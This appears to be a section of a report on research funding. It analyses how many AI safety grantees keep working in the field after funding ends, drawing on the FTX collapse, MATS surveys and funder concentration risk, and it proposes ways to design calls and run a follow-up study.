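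AI safety research came closest to a sudden loss of funding in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, launched in February and supported work on AI risk among other causes. His exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. An American Bankruptcy Institute summary of a Reuters report describes researchers who never received promised money and others who tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, the estate had until November 2024 to file claims against grantees. Some grantees who had been paid therefore spent two years unsure whether they could keep the money.

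Open Philanthropy invited affected FTX grantees to apply for replacement funding, but it judged applications by its usual standards and did not guarantee funding. It later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions, separately from its grants to affected organisations. Nobody seems to have counted how many FTX grantees stayed in AI safety. The replacement funding also depended on another large funder having money to spare, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if several funders ran short of money at the same time.

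### Predictions for 100 grantees

The example below uses a hypothetical call with 100 grantees to illustrate how many might still spend at least a quarter of their research time on AI safety three years after the money ends. Work inside companies counts, even if unpublished. The numbers are guesses that fit the evidence, and no study has measured them.

| Recipients | Number | Still working on AI safety | Would be working on it without the call | Added by the call |
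|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the field | 20 | 15–18 | 15 | 0–3 |
| From adjacent fields | 40 | 10–20 | 6 | 4–14 |
| From distant fields | 10 | 1–3 | 0 | 1–3 |
| Doctoral students | 30 | 12–21 | 9 | 3–12 |
| Total | 100 | 38–62 | 30 | 8–32 |

**People already in the field** should be the most likely to stay, because AI safety is the topic they would return to. The table assumes that 75 to 90% do. The nearest direct evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors and reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Most people already in the field would probably have continued without the grant. Open Philanthropy thought the same of the effective altruist grantees of 2015. The call therefore adds few people from this group, though it could allow them to do more or better work.

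Insiders may also do better with the money. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 small grants from a fund that supports AI safety and related causes. Eleven did as well as expected or better, six did worse, and six had left too little public information to judge. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. Sempere judged success from brief internet searches, so the review shows little about whether grantees stayed in the field.

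**Researchers from adjacent fields**, such as machine learning or software verification, may or may not stay in AI safety after the funding ends. The assumed share who stay is 25 to 50%. The lower figure is based on the British study, in which about a quarter of the extra shift in topic remained after targeted grants, although that is an average shift and not a share of people. The Swedish results are more encouraging because applicants' move towards the funder's topic levelled off instead of fading. But rejected applicants moved as far as winners did, so the table assumes that six of the 40 would have worked on AI safety anyway.

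**Researchers from distant fields**, such as economists or biologists, have the most to learn. In Myers's NIH data, most scientists whose work was far from a call did not respond to it, and Hill and colleagues found that papers have less impact the further their authors move from their previous work. The 10 to 30% in the table is therefore low. It is not lower because ARPA-E did attract scientists who were new to clean energy, and people who apply from distant fields may be unusually determined. Almost none of this group would have entered without the call, so nearly everyone who stays is an addition to the field.

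The estimate for **doctoral students** is 40 to 70%, mainly because they have no earlier research topic to return to. Aditi Raghunathan was a doctoral student when Open Philanthropy named her in its first list of AI fellows in 2018. She is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon and still works on making machine learning reliable. But students are also the most likely to leave when funding stops, as the R01 interruptions showed. The top of the range is below the 80% that MATS reports because fellows who chose an AI safety programme are probably more committed than doctoral students who accepted a grant.

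In the middle of the ranges, 50 of the 100 grantees still work on AI safety, but only 20 of them do so because of the call. A funder that counted all 50 would overestimate its effect by a factor of 2.5. If it wanted to enlarge the field, it would also favour the wrong grants, because insiders are the most likely to stay but funding them adds the fewest researchers.

The total would be as low as 38 or as high as 62 only if all four groups did badly or all four did well. This could easily happen, because they all depend on the same employers and funders.

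### Why more researchers might stay

An AI safety researcher whose grant ends may be able to continue the same work in a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute, whereas a microbiologist usually needs another grant. The 2025 MATS alumni survey suggests that many AI safety researchers do find such jobs, although its figures are inconsistent. Its table implies that about 95% of 106 alumni worked for AI safety organisations, while its summary gives 50 to 80% or more. The 123 people who answered chose to respond, and were probably more successful than those who did not.

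AI safety jobs are hard to get. In interviews in late 2025, 23 people who hire, lead or fund AI safety teams told MATS that the field had many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Organisations therefore hired mainly people who could work independently from the start, and relied on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. The limit is supervision, rather than money as it was for biomedical postdocs after 2003, so more grants for students would not relieve it. Jobs probably do most to help established researchers who move into the field stay in it.

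Grantees also have several funders to apply to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropies. In 2026 the UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, announced the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project, whose partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and government bodies, have made £27 million available. Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing tools, describes plans by DARPA and the NSF for university grants of about $750,000 to $3 million, lasting up to a year. Similarly, microbiome grantees could apply to many NIH institutes.

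The growth in calls since 2015 should also help, because in a growing field a researcher's early papers reach more readers and future colleagues. FLI's first call, in 2015, attracted nearly 300 applications, while the Alignment Project received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. But growth also brings competition, and only about 7% of the Alignment Project's applicants received a grant, compared with about 12% of FLI's.

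### Why more might leave

Changing topic is probably easier in machine learning than in laboratory biology. A researcher who already trains or tests neural networks can often study their safety with the same skills and much of the same software. Some projects need little money to start. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

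Low switching costs make it easier both to enter a topic and to leave it. In the earlier model, if returning to the old topic brings a gain of 0.4 a year and the switching cost is 3, a researcher needs more than seven and a half years of remaining work for the return to be worthwhile. If the cost is 0.5, the threshold falls to fifteen months. A call in machine learning could therefore attract researchers quickly and lose them just as quickly, unless the new topic has become nearly as rewarding as their old one.

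No study seems to have measured how hard it is to switch topics in machine learning, and it may be harder than the price of equipment suggests. Experiments on the most capable models need access that only a few companies can give. Newcomers have to learn which problems are important, and the employers in MATS's interviews considered this judgement especially hard to teach. The pivot penalty also appeared in nearly every field, not just those with expensive laboratories.

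AI companies also want the same skills for other work. In an earlier MATS alumni survey, three people said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, and one of those two also worked on alignment. Three people are too few to suggest a large outflow, but their cases show that people may be able to leave safety work without changing employers or even teams.

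Progress in AI could change all of this within a few years. The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems took over more programming and experiments. Senior engineers already got more out of these systems because they could tell when the code was bad. AI could also make it easier for an outsider to learn enough to enter AI safety, or for a safety researcher to move to another field.

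The apparent variety of funders may give grantees less protection than it seems to. Much of the money comes from AI companies, their employees or investors in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of donations depended on stock-market listings by AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost around 80% of their value within two years. One person who commented on Chen's questions reported that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10%, and would have guessed higher. These are only guesses, but the risk changes what it means to have several funders:

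chance that three independent funders all stop = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

chance that all three stop if they depend on the same companies = up to 10%

In a crash, researchers could lose their grants just as the companies stopped hiring, much as NIH researchers found funding scarce everywhere after 2003. Another commenter suggested that AI safety funding might be worth much less then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Losing the grants could therefore do less harm, but researchers would still need to earn a living, and many might not return if AI sped up again.

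The jobs and the number of funders probably make persistence higher now than it was after the British grants. This advantage depends on a boom, so a funder should not assume it will last until a three-year grant ends.

### Designing a call that lasts

**Committing the money for the whole project** is probably the best-supported choice, because there is strong American evidence that even short funding gaps drive away students and postdocs. FLI's three-year projects ran on consecutive one-year grants, and Open Philanthropy concluded from grantees' feedback that a single multi-year grant would have made planning and hiring easier. Each renewal also risks a gap, and about a fifth of R01 renewals had one. At that rate, a three-year project with two renewals would have a 36% chance of at least one gap (1 − 0.8²).

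The case for grants longer than three years is weaker. Professors in Myers and Tham's survey valued extra money much more than extra time, and no study has varied the length of targeted grants and then followed the researchers. Three years is still short for doctoral students, who need funding until they graduate. A one-year fellowship like OpenAI's works best if the student's university has already agreed to pay for the remaining years.

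**Funding calls should support both trainees and the people who will supervise them.** The case for funding trainees rests mainly on theory and on the wartime contracts, which seem to have left a supply of skilled people when they ended. But the NIH doubling is a warning against paying for more students than the field can later employ, and AI safety organisations already struggle to supervise the junior researchers they have. If 50 senior researchers can each take on one new person a year, a programme that graduates 80 people a year will leave 30 without a place.

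A funder could relieve this by paying established researchers to mentor, or by creating permanent posts. For a permanent post, it could pay the salary at first and have the university agree to take it over when the funding ends. The Dutch geoscientist made this deal with her institute when she used her prize money to hire a colleague. Such posts would suit work that companies have little reason to pay for.

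**A funder should arrange successor funding before the final year of a call.** It can check whether other funders are taking over by tracking its own share of spending on the topic, as in the microbiome example. It should also find out how much of the remaining spending comes from people whose wealth depends on AI companies.

Directors of the Engineering Research Centers complained mainly about how suddenly the money stopped, which supports reducing payments gradually. Joint programmes such as the Alignment Project could help if at least one partner, such as a government, can keep funding the work when company money falls. Governments can also change their priorities, as the American grant terminations showed, so it is better to have both government and company funders.

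**The choice between insiders and newcomers depends on the funder's aim.** A funder that needs results within two years has good reason to back people who already know the subject. Alnor's finding that experienced teams write more highly cited papers supports this, as does Sempere's small review. A funder that wants more people in the field should recruit from adjacent fields, which in the example adds about three times as many people per grantee as funding insiders does. ARPA-E's results suggest that newcomers have to be recruited deliberately, and Myers's results suggest that larger grants alone are an expensive way to attract people from distant fields.

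A call for mixed teams could combine some advantages of both. Coefficient Giving is trying another approach with *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of ambitious new AI safety initiatives. If these initiatives become lasting organisations, they could create supervised jobs, but, as with the American centres, an organisation may survive by moving to a topic with more money.

A funder should check for relabelling, whichever group it prefers. It could ask applicants what they would work on without the grant, and have an expert compare the proposed experiments with those in the applicants' recent papers. If the experiments are the same and only the framing is new, the project may still deserve money, but it should not count as a new entry into the field.

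### A follow-up study that a funder could run

A funder could learn much more about persistence by tracking everyone who applies. It would need little extra information: each applicant's recent publications, career stage, reviewers' scores, and estimate of how much they will work on AI safety in five years with and without the grant. On the application form, applicants could agree to receive a short questionnaire later, whether or not they win a grant.

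The most useful comparison is between applicants just above the funding line and those just below it, because they impressed the reviewers about equally. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, which leaves 41 teams that came close. If about half of each group were still working on AI safety, the difference between them would have a margin of error of 20 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

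Pooling several calls would help. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, which implies roughly 550 rejections. Comparing all the funded and rejected applications would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, but many of the rejected ones would have been far from the funding line and so less comparable. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made around 120 offers. Its mentors ranked the finalists, so a study could compare the last people to receive an offer from each mentor with the first on the waiting list.

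A partial lottery would be better still. The funder would accept the best proposals and reject the worst as usual, then draw lots among those that reviewers could not confidently rank.

Some of the losers will find money elsewhere, which makes the grant look less effective than it was. The study should therefore record all their later funding. If 60% of winners and 50% of losers still work on AI safety, but 40% of the losers received another AI safety grant, the estimated effect of having such a grant is:

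(60% − 50%) / (100% − 40%) = 17 percentage points

This assumes that losing affects people only through the money. If rejection itself discouraged some applicants, the figure would be too high. The simple difference of 10 points measures what the funder's own grant added when other funders were active.

Researchers should answer the questionnaire one, three and five years after the grant ends, rather than after the award. It should ask how they divide their time, who pays for it and what their former students now do. Tracking publications alone would miss people who work at companies that keep their results secret. Sempere found almost no public trace of six of the 23 grants, and later learned that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

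People who have left the field will be less likely to reply. If 80 of 100 grantees reply and 48 of them still work on AI safety, the true share could be between 48% and 68%. Paying people to reply and looking up the jobs of those who don't would narrow this range. An independent team should also do the analysis, because grantees who hope for more money have a reason to tell a funder that they are still committed.

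FLI could run a small version of this study now if it still has its records from 2015. About eight of the 37 winning projects were funded only because Open Philanthropy added money. FLI could compare the later careers of their leaders with those of the leaders of the next eight proposals in the ranking, which were not funded. Sixteen careers are too few to give a reliable rate, but they would cover more than ten years, longer than is possible for any recent call.
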